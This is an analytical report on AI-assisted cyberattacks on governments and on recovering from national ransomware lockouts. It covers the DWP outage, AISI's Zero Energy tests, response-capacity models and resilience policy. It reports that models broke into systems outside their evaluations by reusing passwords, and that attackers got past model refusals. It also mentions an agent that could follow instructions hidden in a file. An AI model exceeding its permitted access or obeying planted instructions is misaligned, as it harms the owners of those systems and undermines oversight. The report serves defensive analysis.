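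Britain had a larger outage the same week. The Department for Work and Pensions, which pays the state pension and most working-age benefits, detected suspicious activity on Wednesday 25 November and took many public systems offline the next day. People could not make new claims for universal credit, the main benefit for those on low incomes, or change existing ones, according to Faisal (2026), in *UK PM Confirms DWP Cyberattack Was AI-Enabled as AI Attacks Surge*. The department kept its job centres open and moved 600 staff to its phone lines.

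AIAIAI.FYI's *DWP restores universal credit online platform six days after AI-enabled cyber-attack* (2026) reports that universal credit's online platform returned after six days, but that the online services for pensions and personal independence payments, a disability benefit, were still down on 2 December. According to Bureau of AI's *UK DWP hack that locked benefits claimants out of online services*, the department said it was making regular payments as normal, while some claimants reported missed or late money. Both could be true if the problems mainly affected new or changed claims, as happened with Costa Rica's payroll in 2022.

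The public evidence that AI was used in the attack on the British government is thin. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that the speed and nature of the activity indicated AI tools and, in the same answer, that the government was confirming it. His office said only that the speed and nature "suggested" it. Martin (2026), in *Cyberattack on British government was AI-enabled, Prime Minister says*, noted that Burnham did not describe the attack and that the government had not said which agency made the assessment. Speed alone is weak evidence of AI, because WannaCry and NotPetya spread around the world in 2017 without it. Investigators may well have better, unpublished evidence.

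### More attacks, familiar weaknesses

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) said on 24 November that it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI, according to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026). Attackers were combining software that security teams had designed to test their own defences with cheap open models, which anyone can download and run. One such program, Artex, was reportedly used in an attack on the European Commission.

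The NCSC added that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses, and that the agents' tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. The benefit was in speed, scale, persistence and cost. Canada's government described the problem similarly.

Three weeks earlier, British officials had been more cautious. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that they pointed to the growing number of flaws software makers were finding, but that experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in attacks using them. Both statements can be true, since attackers may be using AI mostly to replace work they used to do by hand, without yet exploiting many more flaws in total. Neither statement came with a published count, so the size of the rise is unknown.

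### The Zero Energy test

Unlike the real cases, tests can show what an AI model does without human help. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, builds simulated computer networks called cyber ranges and measures how far a model can get into them. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company.

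AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security company SpecterOps. Unlike earlier ranges, it had no deliberate weak path for models to find, and it followed many of the defensive practices that experts recommend. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes how three OpenAI models performed on it, and Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives the times and costs.

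| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. AISI reported that the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools, which it had not seen models do in its ranges before.

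Three conditions made the test easier than a real attack would be. AISI switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. All 23 successful runs were on the same network, so they are strong evidence that the models can reliably break into that network, but weaker evidence about how often they would succeed on others.

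The lack of defenders matters a good deal for a well-run bank but much less for some of the agencies described earlier. Romania's land registry took more than five times the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's median run to notice its intruder.

An alert defender could still make a large difference. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI evaluation company Irregular, found that the model succeeded at every simulated network attack, up from 94% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it scored 52% for evading detection, against 51% for the older model. Irregular also saw no successful attack on fully hardened targets. This does not necessarily contradict AISI's result, because Irregular tested different systems and "hardened" has no fixed meaning.

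The safeguards are the hardest condition to weigh. OpenAI reports that in its tests of attempts to trick the model into helping with attacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. About one request in twelve got past Astra in those tests, though OpenAI also monitors accounts and applies stricter limits to users it considers risky. The attacker in the Mexican case got past Claude's refusals but lost the accounts once Anthropic found out.

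Attackers can run open models on their own machines, so no company can stop them by closing an account. In AISI's tests on The Last Ones, open models trailed the leading closed ones by about seven months. The Decoder reports that each fixed-length attempt cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open model GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. A cheaper model could still cost more per successful attempt if it fails much more often.

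Zero Energy measured whether a model could break in, but not whether it could find and destroy every backup or keep a government from recovering.

AI models have also reached real systems by accident. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta got into systems outside the tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. An old password may therefore be enough to put a network at risk from an AI agent.

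### From a patch to a working attack

When a software maker publishes a patch, attackers can compare the program before and after the change, work out which flaw the patch fixed, and write an attack for machines that don't have the patch yet. This used to require scarce expertise and often a lot of time.

Suppose a ministry installs patches 30 days after their release. If attackers need 20 days to turn a patch into a working attack, the ministry is exposed for 10 days. If AI cuts that time to two days, the ministry is exposed for 28 days. To get back to 10 days, it would have to install patches within 12 days of their release.

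Test results suggest that AI can do part of this work, but not reliably. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a benchmark for exploiting software flaws, but 39.0% on a version that testers rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The lower score is a better guide to how well the model would exploit newly patched flaws, because it may have learned about older ones from its training data. The benchmark does not measure speed, so it cannot show how many days an attacker would save.

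Even a success rate of 39% could matter because there are now so many patches. By November 2026, large technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and the developers of Linux, the operating system that many servers use, fixed more than a thousand in one month. Most of these flaws are probably useless to an attacker, but an intruder may need only one. Patching quickly can also disrupt services, because staff often have to stop a service to install an update and may break something if they skip the testing. Canada's government faced this trade-off when it warned that it might take websites offline for updates.

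So far, this evidence comes mainly from tests. Attackers may already be exploiting newly patched flaws faster, but British officials had not seen this in the overall figures by early November.

### Where the 84% and the 91% come from

Two statistics often appear in discussions of AI and ransomware, and neither measures what readers might assume.

The figure in CBS News' *AI linked to 84% of ransomware attacks, new report finds* comes from the 2026 *Ransomware Risk Report* by Semperis, a company that sells software to protect and restore identity systems. Semperis polled 1,200 IT and security professionals in nine countries, and 84% of the ransomware victims among them said criminals had used AI in the attacks.

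That figure is a share of victims, which can be much higher than the share of attacks. If 100 organisations suffer three attacks each and 84 of them notice AI in one attack, 84% of victims have experienced an AI-assisted attack, but only 28% of the attacks (84 of 300) involved AI.

Victims are poorly placed to know whether attackers used AI. An employee can see that a deceptive email is unusually well written, but not whether a model wrote it. Survey answers also depend on what respondents count as AI use, which could be anything from drafting one email to running a whole intrusion. The Semperis survey is reasonable evidence that security staff believe AI is now common in ransomware attacks, but it does not show that AI caused the damage. Semperis benefits if customers think the danger is growing.

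The second statistic is a 91% rise in ransomware attacks on government bodies between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026, as counted by Comparitech, a website that reviews security products. Kobie (2026) reported in *‘No government entity, large or small, previously targeted or not, is immune’* that Comparitech tracked 132 attacks in the third quarter of 2026, up from 90 in the second. The 91% rise implies about 69 attacks in the third quarter of 2025.

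This figure counts attacks whether or not they involved AI. If attacks were independent of one another, quarterly counts of around 100 would usually vary by about ten in either direction, so a rise from 69 to 132 would be too large to be chance. But attacks often come in campaigns, so one or two busy gangs could account for much of the increase. Better reporting could also raise the number. An attack on a small town counts the same as one on a national ministry, and the total does not measure how long any government was locked out.

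If AI caused the increase, one might expect the new attacks to come from people who could not have carried them out before, or existing gangs to attack more victims without adding staff. The survey and the count don't measure either of these.

### Which stages of an attack are faster?

The evidence is best for the middle of an attack, when the intruder moves through a network and collects data.

| Stage | Best public evidence of AI's contribution |
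|---|---|
| Finding a way in | Amazon researchers said a small group with AI tools broke into more than 600 firewalls in dozens of countries |
| Spreading through the network | Claude Code ran most of the remote commands in Mexico; two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy unaided |
| Collecting and analysing data | The Mexican attacker copied data from 305 servers and used GPT-4.1 to analyse what they stole |
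| Avoiding detection | Irregular found almost no improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra |
| Deleting backups and encrypting files | None in the accounts of the Mexican, Taiwanese, Canadian or British attacks |

None of these cases includes a measurement of how long the same attacker would have taken without AI. Gambit's researchers concluded that AI had substantially reduced the time the Mexican intrusion took, but this is an estimate, though they had the records to make a good one. Zero Energy compares one model's times with another's, not with a human team's.

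AI helps attackers less at the last stage, encryption, because it is already fast. Irish hospitals were reporting failures within two hours of encryption starting. Finding all the backups first takes more work, and an AI agent that can explore an unfamiliar network could probably help. AI may also help an attacker return. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a test in which one model built on a different model's progress, which saved time and money. If a government reconnects its systems before removing every trace of an intruder, the next intruder could build on the earlier one's work in the same way.

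Nobody has publicly attributed any of the long national lockouts to AI. Ireland's and Costa Rica's came before attackers had AI agents, and South Korea's began with a battery fire. Romania's cyber security chief blamed its lockout on leaked passwords and known flaws. The longest interruption linked to AI is in Britain, where some online services were still down on 2 December, after six days. The department that runs them shut them down itself and kept paying most people.

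No one has attributed the more recent lockouts to AI, but that is only moderate evidence that it played no part. In Mexico and Taiwan, investigators could describe what the AI did because they had the attacker's records. Romania's investigators had incomplete firewall logs, so an AI agent could have helped with that attack without leaving any sign.

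## Could AI make national lockouts longer and more widespread?

AI will probably have its clearest effect on how many institutions attackers can lock at once, because it already lets a few people attack many victims. It could also slow recovery, mainly because institutions that lose their systems at the same time compete for the same specialists.

### A model of response capacity

Suppose that attackers lock 27 institutions, the number Costa Rica's president gave in 2022. Restoring each one takes 12 team-weeks, meaning that a single team would need 12 weeks, and the country has 30 teams. The time needed to restore them all is:

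weeks = institutions × team-weeks each ÷ teams

The table starts from these numbers and adds one change at a time.

| Change | Calculation | Weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 27 × 12 ÷ 30 | 10.8 |
| Attackers lock twice as many institutions | 54 × 12 ÷ 30 | 21.6 |
| A quarter of rebuilds fail and teams must repeat them | 21.6 ÷ (1 − 0.25) | 28.8 |
| AI cuts the work by 40% | 28.8 × 0.6 | 17.3 |

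The third row divides by 0.75 because some repeats fail too. Of 100 rebuilds, 25 fail and are repeated, about six of those repeats fail, and so on, for a total of about 133 rebuilds.

Even with AI's help, this recovery takes 60% longer than the original 10.8 weeks. AI would have to cut the work by 62.5% to bring it back to that length.

Only the figure of 27 comes from a real case. The first result is close to the 68 days that Costa Rica's customs platform was down, but only by coincidence, since that platform belonged to a single institution.

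The model assumes that all institutions need the same amount of work, that all teams are equally good and available from the first day, and that AI speeds up every task equally. Its least realistic assumption is that any number of teams can share the work on one institution without getting in each other's way. If only one team could work on each institution, restoring 27 would take 12 weeks and three teams would have nothing to do. Restoring 54 would take 24 weeks, because 24 institutions would have to wait for a team to finish elsewhere.

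The total also doesn't show the order in which institutions are restored. If all 30 teams started with the five most important of the 54 institutions, they would restore those five in two weeks, although the last institution would still return after 21.6 weeks.

### Which input matters most?

Under the formula, the time doubles if attackers lock twice as many institutions, if each institution needs twice as much work, or if the country has half as many teams. The possible increase therefore depends on how far each of these could change in practice.

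The failure rate works differently, because its effect accelerates:

- if 10% of rebuilds fail, recovery takes 11% longer;
- if 25% fail, it takes 33% longer;
- if 50% fail, it takes twice as long;
- if 75% fail, it takes four times as long.

A failure rate of 75% would probably mean that the intruder still controlled something central, such as the identity system. Adding teams would then achieve little until somebody removed the intruder.

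The number of affected institutions can probably change the most. Costa Rica has more than 300 public bodies, and restoring 300 of them with the same 30 teams would take 120 weeks. Foreign help might double the number of teams but is unlikely to increase it tenfold.

The number of institutions affected can overstate the recovery work if they share equipment. In Indonesia, more than 200 institutions lost service, but technicians had one data centre to repair. The number of separate systems to rebuild is therefore more useful for planning than the number of institutions that would lose service.

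### More victims than responders can handle

There is fairly good evidence that AI lets attackers reach more victims. One person using two commercial AI products broke into at least nine Mexican public bodies in under two months. The evidence about strain on responders is older and doesn't involve AI. Managers at Ireland's health service were worried about burnout in the first week of the 2021 ransomware attack.

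Britain's NCSC received 1,831 reports of attacks in the year to August 2026, according to *NCSC annual review* (Constantin, 2026). Of these, 337 needed its support, or six to seven a week, and it rated 80 as nationally significant. The figures do not show how close its staff were to their limit, and many victims also hire private companies.

If responders are close to their limit, a small increase in attacks can cause long delays. Suppose that a response service works on one case at a time, completes ten a month on average, and receives new ones at random. In a standard model of queues, the average time from a victim's call to the end of its recovery is 1 ÷ (10 − new cases per month), in months:

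- with 8 new cases a month, it is half a month;
- with 9, it is one month;
- with 9.5, it is two months.

When the workload rises by less than a fifth, from 8 to 9.5, the average recovery takes four times as long. Real teams can work on several cases at once and take urgent ones first, so the exact numbers would differ, but delays would still grow much faster than the workload.

Attacks on several countries at once could make each lockout last longer. Costa Rica and Ireland both relied on outside specialists. If five governments lost their systems in the same month, they would ask many of the same people for help, so each might get fewer teams. It is reasonable to infer that AI will exhaust response teams in this way, but no publicly documented lockout has tested this.

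### A second attack during recovery

Costa Rica's health system lost the use of its computers 44 days after the Finance Ministry did, while the ministry was still recovering. The second attack hit a different institution, so it widened the lockout but did not undo the ministry's recovery work. In Ireland, somebody reconnected a possibly infected system before investigators had cleared it, which could have let the intruder back in. Both cases show that attackers have opportunities during a recovery, but neither involved AI agents.

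AI could make repeated attempts much easier, since an agent can keep trying without getting tired or bored. In RAND's test, one model continued from another's progress, which suggests that later attempts can build on earlier ones.

Suppose a recovering ministry has a 5% chance each week that someone breaks in again. Over ten weeks, the chance of at least one break-in is 40%. If AI raises the weekly chance to 10%, the ten-week chance rises to 65%. Doubling the recovery time to 20 weeks at the original 5% has almost the same effect, raising the chance to 64%. A slow recovery gives attackers more time to interrupt it, and each interruption makes it slower. The response-capacity model leaves out this feedback because it keeps the failure rate at 25% no matter how long the recovery takes.

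No public measurement shows how much AI raises the chance of a second break-in, so these percentages are only illustrations.

### Finding the backups

If an attacker destroys the backups, the victim has to rebuild data it could otherwise have copied back. If nine of the 27 institutions in the model lost their backups and each needed 24 team-weeks instead of 12, the recovery would take 14.4 weeks instead of 10.8.

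There is little evidence that AI makes this more likely, because neither the documented AI-assisted attacks nor the British tests involved destroying backups. But the models in those tests did things similar to searching a network for backup servers and their passwords, so they could probably find any backups connected to the network.

An AI agent has no more access to a disk locked in a cupboard than a person does. But it could damage the data before an employee copies it to that disk, and the damage might go unnoticed for weeks.

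AI could also make some backups easier to trust. A long intrusion, like the one in Ireland, makes several weeks of backups suspect, but GPT-6.2 Astra typically completed its simulated attack in less than a day. If a real intrusion were that short, a copy from two nights earlier should be clean, and the victim would lose only about two days of data. Attackers could remove this advantage by telling the agent to wait. Investigators would still have to work out when the intruder arrived before relying on the copy.

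### A flaw in software that everyone uses

A single software flaw can expose hundreds of public bodies on the same day. In May 2025 the NCSC said that the time between a flaw's announcement and its first use in attacks had already shrunk to days, and that AI would almost certainly shorten it further.

On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Either flaw let an attacker run their own code on a web server without logging in. *Fixes issued for critical PHP vulnerabilities* (Kelly, 2026) reported that a working exploit was already online when the fixes were announced.

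Amazon later found that someone had tried to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fixes came out (Heaton, 2026, *Your website probably runs PHP. Get it patched today*). A ministry that installed the fixes on 22 October could therefore already have had an intruder for five days. By 28 October, CISA was urging US federal agencies to patch after seeing attacks (Kelly, 2026, *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed*).

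Amazon advised organisations to investigate everything since 17 October. This can be a lot of work even if nobody has broken in. If a government had 2,000 exposed web servers and a specialist needed half a day to inspect each, 50 specialists would take 20 working days. A ministry recovering from ransomware that month would need the same specialists.

The PHP case shows what happens when many institutions share a flaw, but it is not evidence that AI was involved. We infer that AI will make such cases more frequent, because it helps people find flaws and write programs that exploit them. If so, two or three of them could overlap.

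AI could greatly increase the number of victims without finding new flaws, just by helping attackers find organisations that have not installed old patches. Constantin reports that 88% of incidents at large British organisations began in one of four familiar ways: an attack on an application open to the internet, a deceptive email, misuse of a valid account, or an attack on a remote-access service. Martin adds that even hackers linked to foreign states often used flaws that already had a patch.

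### Shutting services down to be safe

During the PHP emergency, the NCSC told organisations to consider taking systems offline if they could not protect them quickly. Dutch government bodies shut down some public sites, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Security Flaws Put Website Uptime at Risk After Dutch Shutdowns* (2026). The Canadian and British shutdowns came a month later.

The strongest evidence that AI could widen lockouts is that Canada and Britain ordered precautionary shutdowns in response to suspected AI-assisted attacks. But such shutdowns have usually lasted days, while the worst ransomware outages have lasted months.

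Short shutdowns can add up. Suppose an agency closes its online services for three days whenever a critical flaw appears in software it uses. Two such flaws a year would take it offline for six days, but 20 would take it offline for 60, slightly longer than Costa Rica's tax platform was down in 2022. The harm would be smaller than in Costa Rica, because staff could clear each backlog before the next closure. But every agency that used the same software would close at the same time.

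A shutdown also has no obvious end, because an agency that has found no intruder has to decide how long to keep looking. Officials may prolong the outage to avoid blame for reopening too early. An attacker might exploit this caution by making an intrusion look larger than it is, to close services without encrypting anything. This tactic is speculative, but it would require few resources.

### AI for defenders

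Defenders can use the same models to find flaws before attackers do. Martin describes Project DROMOS, in which the British government tested advanced AI systems on its own networks. Officials planned a four-week pilot, then extended it to live government systems, where it found "hundreds of potential security issues, including critical vulnerabilities".

Britain has since budgeted £70 million for a centre that will use AI to look for weaknesses across critical infrastructure and the wider economy. A further £60 million will pay for the first phase of Cyber Shield, a national network of AI agents that detect and block attacks. Neither project is mainly about recovery, so if they succeed, they would reduce the number of institutions in the model but not the recovery work each one needs.

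The NCSC expects that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders", because they own their networks and can monitor and change them. It adds that this advantage depends on investment and disciplined use of AI. Costa Rica had the same advantage in 2022, but most of its institutions had no security specialists to use it.

Alan Woodward, a computer security professor at the University of Surrey, said that AI could help defenders find and fix flaws, but that attackers would find them first if defenders lacked access to such tools (EconoTimes, *UK Cyber Agency Warns AI Malware Could Target Critical Infrastructure*, 2026). Even defenders who have the tools still have to install all the fixes, and the NCSC's *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’* tells organisations to get ready for this extra work.

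### What AI could do in a recovery

AI could probably speed up several tasks that delayed the recoveries in Ireland, Romania and Costa Rica:

- **Mapping dependencies.** An AI agent could read configuration files and network records and draft the list of applications and their dependencies that Ireland's health service lacked.
- **Rebuilding code.** Current models can quickly write programs like the ones RECOPE needed to import its handwritten sales records.
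- **Tracing the intruder.** An agent could search millions of log entries for signs of an intruder, as long as the logs still exist, which was a problem in Romania.
- **Checking data.** An agent could compare a restored register with an older copy and look for a deed that explains each difference.

These are inferences from what AI can do in other settings, not results from a national recovery, so the 40% saving in the model is an assumption. The true figure could be much higher or lower.

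False alarms could use up much of the saving. Suppose an AI agent checks a land register with ten million entries and wrongly flags one correct entry in 1,000. Staff would have 10,000 entries to review, which would take one clerk 200 working days at 50 entries a day. If the agent wrongly flagged one in 100, the review would take one clerk 2,000 working days.

An agent also needs wide access to repair a network, but responders have good reason to limit access after an intrusion. An agent with an administrator's account could delete the wrong server or follow instructions the intruder had hidden in a file. It would be safer to let the agent read copies of the data and draft changes for a person to approve, but waiting for approval would limit how fast the work could go.

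### Criminals want to be paid

Criminal gangs have some reason to avoid a national collapse. They need a victim that can still make decisions and send money, and disabling a whole country draws much more attention from police and intelligence agencies. The United States, for example, offered a reward for information on Conti's leaders. The attackers who hit Indonesia's data centre released their decryption key without being paid.

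The NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) says that AI is unlikely to fundamentally change what attackers want, but highly likely to let them work faster, more efficiently and on a larger scale. If that is right, most gangs will still want victims who can recover, but they might have more victims.

This restraint is not very reliable. Conti called for an uprising against Costa Rica's government, and a gang that uses AI agents to attack thousands of networks may not notice that one of those networks runs a country's hospitals. A growing number of inexperienced attackers could also cause damage they don't know how to reverse, since badly written ransomware can destroy files as thoroughly as a wiper.

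Hostile states may want disruption for its own sake. Britain and the EU blamed Russia's FSB security service for an attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025. Constantin reports that the NCSC said the attack could have cut off power to 500,000 people if it had worked.

The NCSC also said in June 2026 that it had handled about 200 incidents affecting Britain's critical infrastructure and its suppliers, and that roughly three-quarters had links to foreign states. EconoTimes reports that these incidents occurred in the 12 months to May, while Computer Weekly reports January to May. The longer period fits better with the NCSC's total of 337 incidents in which it provided support in the year to August. The three-quarters figure does not show how many of these intruders wanted to destroy anything, since states also break into infrastructure to spy or to prepare for a future conflict.

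### Work that AI does not speed up

Some parts of a recovery take about the same time with or without AI. A supplier has to deliver new servers, a cabinet may have to approve the money, and lawyers may have to decide whether an agency can move citizens' data to a foreign cloud. South Korea's cabinet took 25 days to approve the first emergency funds after the Daejeon fire.

Suppose such steps add six weeks to every recovery in the model, and teams do not have to repeat them when a rebuild fails.

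| Situation | Original model | With six fixed weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 10.8 | 16.8 |
| Twice as many institutions | 21.6 | 27.6 |
| A quarter of rebuilds fail | 28.8 | 34.8 |
| AI cuts the other work by 40% | 17.3 | 23.3 |

Every recovery now takes longer, but AI has less effect on its length. Doubling the number of victims lengthens recovery by 64% instead of 100%, and defenders' use of AI shortens it by 33% instead of 40%.

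Attackers also face delays, such as waiting for a victim to decide whether to pay, which can take weeks. But they can attack other victims in the meantime, while a ministry can't use its waiting time as productively. Steps that can't be sped up therefore probably hold back defenders more than attackers.

The six-week estimate is also optimistic if many institutions need hardware at once. A supplier with 500 suitable servers in stock can help one ministry immediately, but it can't supply 50 ministries at once.

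### The NCSC's forecast for 2028

In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC said it was "highly likely" that a ransomware attack on Britain's critical national infrastructure would use AI-powered malware by 2028. Critical national infrastructure includes hospitals, electricity, water and finance.

The term has a defined meaning. The NCSC's assessment team works within Britain's system of professional intelligence assessment, according to the NCSC's *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*. Analysts in that system use a common scale:

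| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | Up to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Realistic possibility | About 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | About 55–75% |
| Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain | About 95% or more |

The NCSC therefore still sees a 10–20% chance that no such attack will happen, which headlines have often left out. The agency's own press release, NCSC's *Cyber chief*, is titled "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026) presents the attacks as certain in its headline but only as likely in its summary.

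The deadline is also ambiguous. EconoTimes takes "by 2028" to mean before 2028 begins, while the press release's two years run until November 2028.

The NCSC has made a separate forecast about old technology. EconoTimes reports that the government told parliament on 8 July that attackers were highly likely to use AI against known weaknesses in older infrastructure systems by 2028. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, an account of a June speech by the NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne, described this only as "likely". On the official scale, that would mean a probability of 55–75% instead of 80–90%. Either the agency became more confident within a few weeks or the account of the speech was less exact.

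Neither forecast is about national lockouts. The first would come true if AI-powered ransomware closed one hospital's booking system for a day, and it includes no estimate of how many institutions such attacks would hit or how long recovery would take. "AI-powered malware" could mean either a program that uses an AI model while it runs or one that a model only helped to write. Under the second meaning, the forecast may already have come true without anyone being able to prove it.

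### How earlier forecasts turned out

In January 2024 the NCSC said that AI would almost certainly increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. That forecast is hard to check because nobody knows how many attacks there would have been without AI. The agency also said that more sophisticated uses would very likely remain limited to attackers with good training data and other resources. By the end of 2025, one person was using commercial AI products to break into Mexican agencies, so cheap access to powerful models spread faster than the NCSC seemed to expect.

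In its 2025 forecast, the NCSC judged a "fully automated, end-to-end advanced cyber-attack" unlikely before 2027, according to ISMS.online, a company that sells compliance software. Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy, a test with no defenders, in late 2026. Without defenders, the result does not refute the forecast, but the ability arrived at the early end of what the NCSC had expected.

Official forecasters disagree more about how soon AI will increase the risk from cyber attacks than about whether it will. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) warned that AI would transform both attack and defence within months. In November, Horne spoke of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents in the coming months, but gave no percentage. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands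 a response*, published on 1 December or shortly afterwards, said that the progress of the most advanced models changes the risk for all organisations.

The main counterargument to these warnings comes from the agency that issued them, the NCSC, which believes defenders will keep a structural advantage. The two views are compatible if AI helps well-run organisations while neglected ones fall further behind. A country's average security could then improve even as its weakest ministries became easier for attackers to lock.

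## What can a government prepare in advance?

A government that loses hundreds of systems at once cannot restore them all at the same time, so it needs to have agreed beforehand which functions to restore first and how to manage without the others. An Estonian working group published a method for choosing these priorities in June 2026. *National Cyber Resilience in the Age of AI* (Raieste, Grünberg et al., 2026) recommends that each country define a minimum viable state and write it into law.

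Four of the ten authors are senior Estonian officials or work for state IT bodies. Two, including the lead author, work for Nortal, which sells digital systems to governments. Nortal could gain from some of the paper's advice, such as replacing old systems with hardened ones, but would gain much less from the advice to retire unused systems and rehearse working on paper.

### Choosing what must not fail

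Under the paper's test, a function belongs in the minimum viable state only if even a brief outage, of hours at most, would directly put lives at risk, endanger public order or the constitutional system, undermine the state's authority, stop payments from being settled, or damage trust across the whole country. A politically important service doesn't qualify if it can run acceptably in a reduced form. The paper also recommends capping the list, because protecting every function equally would leave all of them poorly protected.

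| Tier | Examples | Tolerable loss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable state | Population, court and property registers; power and water control; hospital systems and emergency lines; payments between banks | Minutes |
| Regulated essential services | Taxes and benefits; customs; transport; other health services | Hours to days |
| Wider economy | Small companies; local councils' back offices | Best effort, with limits |

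The test suits short outages better than long ones. Romania managed without its land registry for 28 days, which was costly but did not endanger life or public order. The main reason to put property registers in the top tier is therefore that a country must not lose the records or have reason to doubt them. Benefits, including pensions, are in the second tier because a payment can safely be a day late, but a pensioner who goes unpaid for three months may be unable to buy food. A government planning for long lockouts should therefore ask what happens to each function after a day, a week, a month and three months.

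Raieste and colleagues require a fallback that the state has actually run, whether on paper, in parallel or with help from allies, and a public schedule of rehearsals. They also want a register of what each function depends on, who supplies it and what would replace it. They do not list what each function must be able to do offline.

The national cases suggest what an offline list might contain:

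- an emergency line can take a call, find the address on a paper map and reach an ambulance by radio;
- a hospital can look up each patient's allergies, medicines and main diagnoses;
- a land registry can stamp applications with the time of receipt and stop issuing extracts;
- a treasury can pay people from a recent list.

### The paper's other five policies

The second policy would create several independent versions of the most important services that verify identities, signatures and the contents of official registers, so that one compromise cannot disable them all. The third would set compulsory security rules with independent audits, and let a regulator suspend an unsafe system or force it onto its fallback, as an aviation regulator can ground aircraft. Such an order would itself cause an outage, so it would help only if the fallback worked.

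The fourth policy would give defenders legal authority in advance to act quickly, subject to later court review. The state would keep an up-to-date map of its systems, which Ireland and South Korea both lacked when they needed one. The fifth would create a reserve of trained volunteers to reinforce the permanent staff. The sixth includes a duty to disclose serious incidents within 24 hours. Costa Rica's Finance Ministry and Romania's land registry both gave early assurances that proved wrong, so a disclosure deadline should allow officials to say what they do not yet know.

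The paper doesn't test these proposals as a package. Some of them, such as backup ways to prove identity, have been used in a real emergency in Estonia.

### Paying pensions for three months

An invented example shows how much a government can prepare in advance. A country pays 300,000 pensioners an average of €700 a month, or €210 million in total. Ransomware locks the pension office's systems just after the April payment, and the office expects to be without them until August.

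| Question | Answer prepared in advance |
|---|---|
| Who must be paid? | Everyone on the April list, except people who have died, plus new pensioners at a provisional flat rate |
| From which list? | An offline copy of each month's payment file, with names, identity numbers, bank accounts and amounts |
| Through which bank? | The central bank, or a named commercial bank if the usual link is down; post offices pay people without accounts from a printed list |
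| On whose authority? | The finance minister or a named deputy, under a law that allows three such payments before parliament must approve more |

At 200 characters for each pensioner, the list takes up about 60 megabytes, so it fits on a memory stick. The office should encrypt it and keep the password somewhere else, because a thief could otherwise learn every pensioner's bank details. The office should also check once a year that the second bank can read the file.

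Costa Rica's experience with repeated payrolls shows why the office also needs to handle exceptions. Suppose that each month 1,000 pensioners die and 1,200 people retire. If the office repeated the April list in May, June and July, it would make 6,000 payments (1,000 + 2,000 + 3,000) to people who had died, worth €4.2 million, or 0.7% of the total. It would also miss 7,200 payments to new pensioners.

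To avoid both errors, clerks would have to record about 2,200 changes a month, or 100 each working day. They could do this on one computer that is never connected to the network, using paper notices from registrars and employers. Two people should approve each addition, because a dishonest clerk could otherwise add a fake pensioner.

The plan does not fund the three payments, so the treasury would still have to find €630 million even if the same attack stopped tax collection.

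### Offline backups and timed drills

An offline backup protects data only if staff can restore it, and a drill measures how long that takes. Staff start with empty machines on a separate network, restore one system from the offline copy and have the system's usual users check the results. They should time the drill from the order to begin until a user completes a real task, such as issuing a certificate. They should also start without the usual identity system, because losing it is one of the main obstacles after an attack.

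Copying data back from a backup can by itself take longer than the recovery time objective allows. At 200 megabytes a second, 20 terabytes takes about 28 hours. The 850 terabytes on South Korea's lost staff drive would have taken 49 days through one connection at that speed, or about five days through ten. An agency that has only restored a single file would not discover this problem until it had to restore all its data.

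Most of the cost is staff time, since disks and tapes are fairly cheap. A team that spends a week on each system could test about 45 a year. That is enough for a minimum viable state, but not for all 709 systems that stopped in South Korea.

Evidence from real outages supports keeping backups out of an intruder's reach. Romania's agency rebuilt its servers from surviving copies, and Ireland's health service had begun restoring from disks and tapes before it received the decryption key. The evidence for timed recovery drills is weaker, because no national case shows how much sooner a government recovered after practising. The argument for drills is that they reveal missing passwords, unreadable tapes and unrealistic targets while there is still time to fix them.

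### A spare identity system

Governments need a backup way to identify both citizens and staff. Estonia had to rely on its backup for citizens in 2017, when a flaw in the chips of its identity cards forced it to suspend the certificates on about 750,000 cards. Raieste and colleagues write that the country kept functioning because people had more than one way to prove who they were. The case shows that a second method can replace the first, but because nobody had broken into the system, it doesn't show that the second method would still work if an intruder did.

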